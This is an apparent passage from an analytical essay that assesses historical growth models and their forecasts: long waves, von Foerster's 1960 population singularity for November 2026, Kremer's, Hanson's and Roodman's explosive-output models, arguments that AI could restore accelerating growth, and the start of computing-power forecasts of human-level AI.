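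AI has arrived more than a decade earlier than Berry and Elliott's timeline implies. They could still argue that it will transform work and daily life after the 2036 peak, but a technology with hundreds of millions of weekly users in 2025 is hard to describe as an innovation of the 2040s. Their price forecast is more useful because it is specific. The high inflation of 2021 and 2022 fits their timeline, which has prices rising in this period, although the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation. A decade of low inflation with no stagflation around 2036 would be strong evidence against them.

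If the next wave fails to arrive, both groups could explain its absence without giving up their theories. Grinin and colleagues think that Kondratiev waves may disappear once the cybernetic revolution is complete, and Berry and Elliott say that governments could end the rhythm by taking control of what people buy and sell.

### What a long wave can forecast about AI

Even if long waves are real, which is statistically uncertain, they describe economic growth, prices or, for Perez, how far a technology has spread, not the abilities of machines. A theorist who has identified the phase correctly could warn that investors are building too much, that a crash is likely, and that productivity gains will come years after the spending. The theorist still couldn't say whether AI models in 2030 will be slightly or vastly better than today's. Investors could lose their money in either case, as they did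 in the crash of 2000–03 while computer chips kept improving.

A crash could slow AI by cutting the money for research and data centres. To estimate how much, a forecaster needs to know how progress depends on spending, and can't learn that from the phase of a wave. Berry and Elliott mention that some experts expect an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve AI by themselves, but a 55.8-year price cycle doesn't make that more or less likely in a given decade.

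The best defence of the long-wave approach is that forecasters should predict AI's effect on jobs, incomes and output rather than its capability. This effect is what matters to most people, and it depends on how quickly firms and governments adapt. Kishtainy argues from past general purpose technologies that the full effect will take time and will depend on organisation and policy. Electric motors, for example, could free factory machines from the belts that linked them to a central steam engine, but owners gained most after they had changed how they produced, and the equipment and cables required cheap steel. Knowing in 1890 exactly how efficient motors would become would have been little help in predicting when factory output would rise.

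This defence is sound for output, but it doesn't establish how long the delay will be, and it could be shorter than in the past. Software can reach the whole world almost at once, while railways and power lines took decades to build. Sufficiently capable AI might also do part of the work of redesigning factories, which steam engines and motors couldn't do. In that case, the speed of diffusion would depend partly on AI capability, which long-wave theory can't forecast.

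## The population equation that pointed to November 2026

The best-known forecast from a historical growth model comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in *Science* by three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois. They fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population and calculated that, if growth kept following the same pattern, the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

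### A growth rate that rises with population

Let N be the population and a its growth rate, so that

dN/dt = a · N

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. That produces a logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his students thought that people were different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate well are in a contest in which one's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger population may then be better at overcoming hazards and finding food, so each person becomes more "productive", by which the paper means the surplus of births over deaths. The three researchers therefore assumed that

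a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from the data.

If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population and dN/dt = a₀N². The consequence is easiest to see by following 1/N:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) · dN/dt = −a₀

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Calling that date t₀ gives

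N = 1 / (a₀ · (t₀ − t))

For other values of k, the same steps with N^(−1/k) in place of 1/N lead to

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The date t₀ is the finite-time singularity, or "doomsday" in the paper's terms. The growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on the time left. When k is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t₀. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling takes about 34 years, the one after it 17 and the one after that 8.

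### The fit to two thousand years

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹

The root-mean-square error was about 7%. An exponent so close to 1 means that the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population, although the paper introduces the link between the two as weak. The fit only gives a date in mid-November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025) calls the choice of day a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

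An error of 7% over two millennia is impressive for an equation with three constants, and it gave the researchers confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Nobody had counted the world's population in Charlemagne's time, so these calculations presumably rest on figures that scholars reconstructed much later.

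The researchers also argued that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in years but misleading in terms of growth. By the equation, the population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960. It would double another five times by the end of 2024, and then infinitely many times in the two years before November 2026.

The range of ±5.50 years describes how closely the data fix the date if the equation keeps holding. It leaves out by far the larger risk, that the equation stops holding. Even if the equation held, the date was less certain than the range suggests. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette later used data up to 2000 and tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date allowed a decent fit with a different exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14, because one constant could make up for another, as with the ceiling of an S-curve.

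### How the forecast compares with the population

With the fitted constants, the equation is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The table compares it with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | United Nations | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% |
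| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | no meaning |

In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the equation was more accurate than most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but that the population began to fall behind it in about 1993. The table gives the same date to within a year or two. It also shows that the population was ahead of the equation until the two curves crossed in the mid-1990s, so the equation looked most accurate just before the population fell behind it.

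The actual growth rate had diverged from the equation's much earlier. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.7% under the equation. Between 1975 and 1990 it grew by 1.8% a year, compared with 2.3%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that growth peaked in the early 1960s. The paper's central claim, that growth keeps accelerating, was therefore wrong within a few years of publication. The population forecast stayed close for another three decades because the equation's figure had started too low and was catching up.

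On current UN estimates, the population grew by about 1.9% a year during the 1950s. A naive forecast that extends that rate from 1960 gives 5.4 billion people in 1990, which is closer to the truth than the equation's 5.0 billion. It also gives nearly 11 billion in November 2026, about a third too many. Forecasters in 1960 didn't have these estimates, so they might have done somewhat worse. Still, the equation's record up to 1990 is weak evidence for hyperbolic growth, since ordinary exponential growth explains the same thirty years at least as well. The exponential forecast was also much less wrong after 1990, when the two differ most.

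### Why the feedback broke

Leaving migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. For most of the period covered by the 1960 fit, birth rates were high and growth depended mainly on the death rate. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes past growth to better medicine, hygiene and food production, which kept more children alive, rather than to parents choosing to have more babies. АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports a study suggesting that the world's fertility has now fallen below the level that replaces each generation.

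Growth from falling death rates has a limit, because a death rate can't drop below zero. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so the population couldn't have grown by more than about 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. In the equation, growth passes that rate in the late 1990s. By the start of 2025 it is above 50% a year, which would require every woman of childbearing age to have about two babies a year. So the equation was bound to fail before its singularity, even if families had stayed as large as in 1960.

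Families became much smaller instead. Women had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, attributes the change to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Contraception made smaller families easier to plan. Once most children survived, parents no longer needed several births to be confident of raising two or three.

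The paper was partly right about cooperation. Food production kept up with the population, as the researchers expected, and people kept pooling their knowledge. But the researchers treated the growth rate as a measure of living standards, and so wrongly assumed that a more prosperous population would also grow faster. Since the 1960s, living standards have risen while population growth has slowed. More prosperity no longer leads to more people, but some growth models track output instead of population, and their users ask whether AI could restore that feedback.

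### A warning or a forecast

The article's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the prediction would come true and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth.

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to control births. They calculated that the birth rate would need to fall to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. They listed ideas already in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and space travel, but didn't say which they favoured. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers and found no sign that he wanted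 coercion. When a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that she and others were being forced to have children they didn't want, he replied that he agreed completely.

But the article also states plainly that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and that technology will feed everyone for at least three more generations. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and von Foerster defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. Many readers took the equation literally. According to SciTechDaily, it entered textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it to tell a Canadian parliamentary committee that pesticides were essential, and in 1971 it was cited in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

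The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, almost exactly what the researchers recommended. Their warning probably caused little of the decline, although MacEachern credits the world with following their advice. Growth peaked within a few years of the article, before any policy based on it could have had much effect, and incomes, schooling and urban life changed in countries where hardly anyone had heard of it.

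If the forecast was conditional on population growth continuing to accelerate, the later slowdown doesn't refute it. On that reading, von Foerster and his students were right that accelerating growth couldn't continue indefinitely. But anyone planning for 2026 needed to know whether it would continue until then, and a curve fitted to past population couldn't show that. Data on births, deaths and how many children parents wanted would have been more useful.

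### A predicted peak in 2030

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time because hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on such a plot. From soon after 1700 until 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, three years after the date calculated in 1960.

Before 1700, growth accelerated much more slowly, and the number of people added each year quadrupled when the faster growth began. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. His curve and the 1960 equation both give about 580 million people in 1700, but for the time of Christ his curve gives about 190 million and the 1960 equation only 95 million. On his analysis, the 1960 equation describes about three centuries of industrial growth but fits the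 rest of the two thousand years poorly.

After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To follow them, Yakovenko changes the formula to

N(t) = C / √((tₛ − t)² + τ²)

where C is 2.63 × 10¹¹, tₛ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, τ keeps the denominator away from zero, and the population peaks at C/τ, or about 8.2 billion. It then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

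The data up to 2023 show growth slowing but no peak. The formula produces the peak, placing it at the date of the old singularity whatever the value of τ, and makes the decline mirror the rise. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, modified the same hyperbola in 1996 so that the population levels off without falling. Yakovenko argues convincingly that Kapitza's curve doesn't match the data, because the annual increase in population should be largest at the singularity but has already started to decline. Ruling out Kapitza's curve doesn't show that the population must shrink.

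Yakovenko also suggests why the acceleration had to end. In hyperbolic growth, the population takes less and less time to grow substantially, and he thinks this time can't become shorter than a human life. His fitted minimum is 64 years, which is about the length of a life. This plausibly explains why growth would stop accelerating, but not why a decline should start in 2030.

The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its demographers project births and deaths separately for each age group, so they can account for age structure, which a curve fitted to total population misses. Frank Swiaczny, a German population researcher quoted by dpa-AFX, explains that the population is still growing because large generations born earlier are now reaching childbearing age. People are also living longer. Both effects can keep the total rising for decades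 after family size has fallen.

The world's population may well peak earlier than the UN projects. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now sees an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) reports that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. The study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, reported by АПН, puts the peak at about 9 billion by 2056. Both dates are still more than twenty years after Yakovenko's.

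The size of Yakovenko's predicted peak is already in doubt. The UN's estimate for 2026 is above his maximum of 8.23 billion. He fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower but had reached 8.06 billion in 2023. If they keep growing by about 70 million a year, they will pass his maximum in about 2026. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030, a delay he considers tiny on the scale of human history. For the peak to come in 2030, annual births would have to fall by about half within four years, from about 130 million to the number of deaths, which is now a little over 60 million.

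## Growth models that project an explosion of world output

Von Foerster and his students fitted their curve without an economic theory to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in 1993. Other forecasters have applied similar ideas to world output, which kept growing quickly after population growth had peaked, and several projected an explosion of output around the middle of this century. These forecasts have been inaccurate so far, but the theory gives a specific reason why AI might restart the acceleration.

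### Kremer's model

Many people can use an idea at once, so inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. He adds two older assumptions, that land is fixed and that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence.

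Let A be the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. Output is

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

where α is less than 1. Setting T to 1 and dividing by p gives income per person:

y = A · p^(α−1)

With technology unchanged, more people on the same land means a lower income for each. If population adjusts at once, income always returns to the subsistence level, ȳ, and the population is as large as technology allows:

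p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share, 1−α. The exponent is then 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The assumption about invention is that technology's growth rate is proportional to population, with g measuring each person's inventiveness:

(1/A) · dA/dt = g · p

Since p varies with A to the power 1/(1−α), population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

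(1/p) · dp/dt = g/(1−α) · p

This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1, including its singularity.

Kremer knew that population growth had already peaked, and a fuller version of his model allows for this. Population takes time to respond to income and can only grow so fast, so as technological growth speeds up, it eventually exceeds population growth and income starts to rise. Kremer assumes that above a certain income, further increases reduce population growth, as studies of modern families suggest. Rising income therefore ends the acceleration. The 1960 equation had no such mechanism. Kremer proposed his two decades after the peak, so his explanation of the slowdown was not a prediction.

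### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and close to zero when the population was close to zero, as the model requires. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. Three other sets of population estimates led to the same conclusion.

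The model describes the distant past less well than the 92% suggests. Most of the variation comes from the last three centuries, when population growth rose from about 0.3% to 2% a year. At half a percentage point of growth per billion people, the 7 million people alive in 4000 BC should have increased by about 0.004% a year. Kremer's table gives 0.07%, nearly twenty times as much. The error hardly affects the fit because both figures are so close to zero.

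His other test compares regions that lost contact with one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If each region began with similar technology and a population in proportion to its land, the largest should have had the most inventors and advanced fastest. Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

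| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order for technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, much smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with size, the four regions that were still inhabited would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

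Those odds assume that nothing else varied with size, but the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming, which could produce much the same ranking. Kremer's equation predicts the ranking better than it predicts the actual densities. To match the density of the Old World, he had to make the effect of population more than six times as strong as he had measured from world history. Even then, the equation gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure. He suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality. The comparison is decent evidence that larger populations produce more ideas, but poor evidence that growth is exactly proportional to population.

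### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson replaced the single accelerating curve with a series of exponential ones. In June 1998 he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might switch to a faster mode of growth within about 50 years, and then take between one month and four years to double. The full argument is in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in May 2000.

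Hanson fitted three exponential modes, blended at the transitions, to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth brings a similar jump, output will double about every two weeks. To estimate when the switch would come, Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. This gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he used, and another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the final version, Hanson (2000) expected a doubling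 time of days.

Hanson also tested the approach on data that ended in 1900. A simpler version, which added four exponentials together, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The blended version predicted only a 22-fold increase because it placed the industrial transition about 40 years after the date he later estimated. The simpler version's result is impressive, but a forecaster in 1900 would have had to choose between the two without knowing the outcome, and Hanson prefers the blended version.

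The preferred version can now be checked against growth since 2000. The fit places the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the old and new modes' rates. Averaging the growth rates for doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years, or growth of nearly 6% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson repeated that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but so far it has moved away from that rate.

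Slow growth in the industrial mode doesn't rule out a faster mode later. However, Hanson calculated the next mode's speed by multiplying the current mode's speed by a factor based on three past transitions, two in the economy and one in the evolution of animal brains. That is even less data than long-wave forecasters had, since they could average four intervals.

### A singularity in 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and two centuries of American share prices, and found that world output was compatible with the same kind of curve. A plain hyperbola fitted to population put the singularity in 2078. Adding waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches reduced the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056.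 A similar fit to the Dow Jones share index gave 2053.

The published date for the singularity is 2052 ± 10. The range comes from refitting the population curve to eight versions of the data, most of which left out a few of the earliest or latest points. Seven of the eight gave similar dates. The exception was the version that ended in 1970, the only one with no data from after population growth peaked. The range therefore shows how closely the other seven dates agree, not the probability of a singularity in that period. A second solution for the full data, with a worse fit, put the date in 2079, well outside the range.

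By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades. Johansen and Sornette replied that real systems never reach a mathematical infinity. A coin spinning on a table turns faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They interpreted the slowdown in population growth as a similar sign that humanity was entering the transition. This interpretation makes the theory very hard to test, because faster growth would also have supported it.

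They expected the Dow Jones index, then at about 11,000, to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025. Since 2000 it has risen by about 6% a year, with no sign of accelerating towards infinity.

### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted a forecast that allowed for accidents such as plagues and wars. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growth rate of world output y is roughly

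s · y^B + δ + a random shock

The constant δ covers steady losses or gains, such as equipment wearing out. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks, and if B is positive, growth tends to accelerate. Each shock changes y and so affects all later growth. For example, a plague in the Middle Ages could delay the industrial revolution.

Roodman estimated the constants from figures for world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. He found a B of 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. A companion article, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), describes simulations of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

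In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median year of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years on either side. The calculated probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Nobody should adopt that figure as their own estimate because, as Roodman notes, the simulations include random shocks and errors in the constants but no uncertainty about whether the equation is right.

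Roodman tested his model more thoroughly than the other forecasters tested theirs. He ran hindcasts for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, comparing actual output with values simulated from earlier data only. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and in 1870 and 1913 it was above the 90th percentile. On all four dates since 1990, it was low in the range. The model therefore understates growth during the industrial revolution and overstates it now, so it is missing whatever caused both deviations.

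The overstatement has since grown. Roodman's smooth trend line through the same data has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two points imply annual growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, compared with actual growth of about 3%. Another seven years of steady growth make the line a poor description of the present, though they don't disprove an explosion in the 2040s. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend.

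Roodman thinks the result shows that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and he doesn't expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources to the model, an explosion can use them up and turn into a collapse.

The infinity may come only from treating time as continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, show that hyperbolic models which advance in separate steps can grow extremely fast but never reach infinity on a particular date. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows by a tenth of its square each year. In continuous time, it is infinite after ten years. In yearly steps, it is only about 6 after ten years, though it passes 16,000 five years later. Bellina and colleagues therefore warn against using the fitted constants of such models for long-term predictions. Their argument removes the infinity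 but doesn't explain why growth stopped accelerating.

### How AI could restore the feedback

Kremer's model suggests why growth stopped accelerating. Once richer people began to have fewer children, higher output no longer produced more inventors, and machines raised output but couldn't invent anything. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that some standard growth models fit this history well, because they produce accelerating growth when output increases population and are consistent with growth not having accelerated since 1880.

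If AI could do everything that workers and researchers do, output could be spent on more AI, which would raise output further. Davidson developed this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

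The argument depends on which inputs an economy can accumulate. In one of Kremer's examples, labour accounts for 60% of production, capital for 30% and land for 10%. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, a 23% increase, so each additional machine adds less output than the last. If AI can substitute fully for workers, the economy can double its labour as well, which multiplies output by 2^0.9, an 87% increase. Land is then the only fixed input, and a 7% improvement in technology is enough to offset its fixed supply. If technology improves by more than that each time the economy doubles its machines and AI workers, output more than doubles each time. Growth then accelerates if the economy reinvests a constant share of its output.

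A common reply is that ideas are getting harder to find, so more researchers might not produce faster progress. Kremer's general model allows for this by writing research as

dA/dt = g · p^ψ · A^φ

where ψ measures the effect of more researchers and φ the effect of existing technology. If φ is less than 1, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in technology. Growth still accelerates if researchers multiply with output and ψ is greater than (1−φ)(1−α). Kremer chose values to match both ancient population growth and modern productivity growth, and got a ψ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. With land's share at one-third, the right-hand side is 0.2, far below 1.2. The same condition applies if AI workers take the place of people in the equations. Roodman makes a similar point, that total output can accelerate even while the returns to research fall.

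With the same values and no AI, if population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at ψn/(1−φ), which is twice the rate of population. If population stops growing, technology also stops growing in the long run. This is more pessimistic than the usual forecast of steady growth. Because nothing in this model keeps growth constant once population levels off, AI wouldn't have to interrupt a naturally constant trend.

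How quickly an explosion would follow depends on how much better AI becomes at improving AI. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and that its capability doubles every 18 months while humans do the engineering. At that rate, it matches humans after ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, and its growth rate becomes proportional to its capability. The singularity follows about two years later. If the growth rate instead rises only with the logarithm of capability, there is no singularity. Kendiukhov used computer processing speed to represent capability and offers the dates only as an illustration. Past growth can't show which assumption is right, because it all happened while humans did the engineering.

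The restored-feedback argument is stronger than the dated forecasts because it explains why acceleration stopped and what would have to change for it to resume. But it makes the date depend on when AI can replace human researchers and workers, which can't be determined from population or output figures. The argument therefore doesn't support the specific dates of 2047 and 2052.

### Unreliable data and separate regimes

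In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, disputes the historical evidence. He argues that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that history may instead consist of separate growth regimes, with the industrial revolution as a break between them.

The first objection is hard to answer. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Three of Kremer's earliest figures come from an article that, according to Hanson, cited no sources and was not peer reviewed. The economist J. Bradford De Long warns that rough agreement among different authorities' population estimates doesn't make them correct.

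The forecasts aren't independent of one another either. Hanson used the same output series as Johansen and Sornette, which De Long built largely from population estimates. For periods without income data, he inferred income from population growth. The early part of the series therefore can't be used to confirm that output accelerated separately from population.

Kremer's own table supports the second objection. From 4000 BC to the year 1, population grew from 7 million to 170 million, an average of 0.08% a year. From then until 1600 it grew to 545 million, or 0.07% a year. The world had many times more potential inventors in the later period, yet growth was no faster. This looks more like one long farming era with a constant growth rate than a hyperbola.

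Kremer's data show clearer acceleration because they start earlier. In them, growth averages less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. But the middle figure combines five almost stagnant millennia with faster growth after farming had spread, so it is also compatible with separate growth regimes. Kremer attributes some of the slow growth in later centuries to disasters such as the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, but these came after 1200, and growth was also slow for most of the first millennium.

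In a comment under Garfinkel's post, Roodman agrees that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal debate, but he objects to judging rival curves by eye. If a modeller specifies only that history is some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because the error absorbs any difference. If the modeller also specifies how the random shocks behave, the model can at least be tested and fail, as Roodman's own did in the hindcasts.

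Garfinkel's objections weaken the hyperbolic forecasts more than they weaken the argument about AI. Even if growth has come in separate regimes, it has sped up sharply at least twice, and AI could start a third acceleration. But two earlier accelerations give almost no basis for predicting when the next will come or how large it will be. The claim that more researchers produce more ideas also doesn't depend on ancient population figures, since economists can study modern research directly.

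### Signs of an approaching explosion

Another way to test the idea is to look for early signs in recent economic data. If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth should speed up and a rising share of income should go to the owners of machines. Kendiukhov reports that the economist William Nordhaus ran several such tests in 2015 and found that a singularity didn't appear to be near.

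These tests use much better data than curves fitted to ten thousand years of history, and anyone can repeat them as new data arrive. They are good evidence against the claim that an explosion was already under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about later decades, because machines in 2015 could not do most kinds of research or office work. If the feedback begins only when AI can replace researchers, as in Kendiukhov's model, the data may show little sign of it until shortly before growth accelerates.

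Some critics consider growth of 30% a year too far outside past experience to take seriously. Davidson replies that the growth rate has risen greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another increase. This is a good reason to give such growth a probability above zero. But it applies equally well to any century, so it can't justify a high probability for this one.

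### Bottlenecks

The most serious objection to the argument about AI is that a few things AI can't do, or can't do quickly, could hold back everything else. The calculation with Kremer's shares assumes that abundant inputs can partly make up for scarce ones. If instead every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, and AI takes over 90% of the work at almost no cost, people can move to the remaining 10% and output can rise tenfold. It can't rise further until AI can do the remaining tasks, however much computing power the economy adds.

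Even in this case there could be a period of explosive growth, because a bottleneck of this kind limits how large output can become but still allows very fast growth before that limit is reached. At 30% a year, output would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. If AI took over 99% of the work, output could rise a hundredfold, which would take about 17 and a half years at the same rate. But nearly all workers would have to move into the remaining tasks within those years, much faster than workers have changed occupations in the past.

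Physical investment imposes a different limit. AI researchers need chips, power stations and laboratories, and some experiments take a fixed time. Adding researchers can't reveal the ten-year effects of a drug in a month. AI might design faster experiments or better chip factories, but it couldn't benefit from them until it had done so. If building and testing took long enough, AI could raise growth from 3% to perhaps 6% a year, still far below 30%.

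Governments could also slow the process. Marchetti's curve for nuclear power failed partly because the industry couldn't build without licences. Data centres, drugs and driverless vehicles need official approval too. Countries that allowed faster growth would gain an economic and military advantage, which would give others a reason to follow. But this pressure may be weak if people think the technology is dangerous.

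In Kremer's equation, scarce natural resources are only a small obstacle to growth, because a small improvement in technology offsets fixed land. That result depends on land's share of costs staying at 10%. If energy or minerals became hard to replace, their share of costs would rise as everything else became abundant, and each further doubling of output would require a larger improvement in technology. The dispute is therefore mainly about how easily an economy can substitute AI for whatever remains scarce. Historical growth models can't settle this, because their data cover only centuries in which people did the inventing.

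## Forecasts of human-level AI from computing power

The idea that AI could restart accelerating growth does not specify when machines will be able to replace researchers. Since the 1970s, some forecasters have tried to predict the date from trends in computer hardware. They estimate how much computing the human brain does, extrapolate how much computing a fixed sum of money will buy, and find the year when the two will be equal.

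Let B be the brain's computing power, C the computing power that the sum buys today and d the time it takes to double. The forecast date is then

today + d · log₂(B/C)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of B, so an error in estimating the brain's computing power has a limited effect. If B is ten times too low, the date moves by 3.3 doubling times, or five years when computing power doubles every 18 months. An error in the doubling time, d, matters more. A goal 18 doublings away takes 18 years to reach if computing power doubles every year, but 36 years if it doubles every two years. The formula predicts only when the hardware will be available, so the forecaster has to argue separately that intelligent software will follow.

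### Moore's law as a forecasting tool

The doubling time usually comes from some version of Moore's law. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. AI forecasters prefer to count calculations per second per $1,000, because a transistor isn't a unit of computing. This measure also captures improvements in design.

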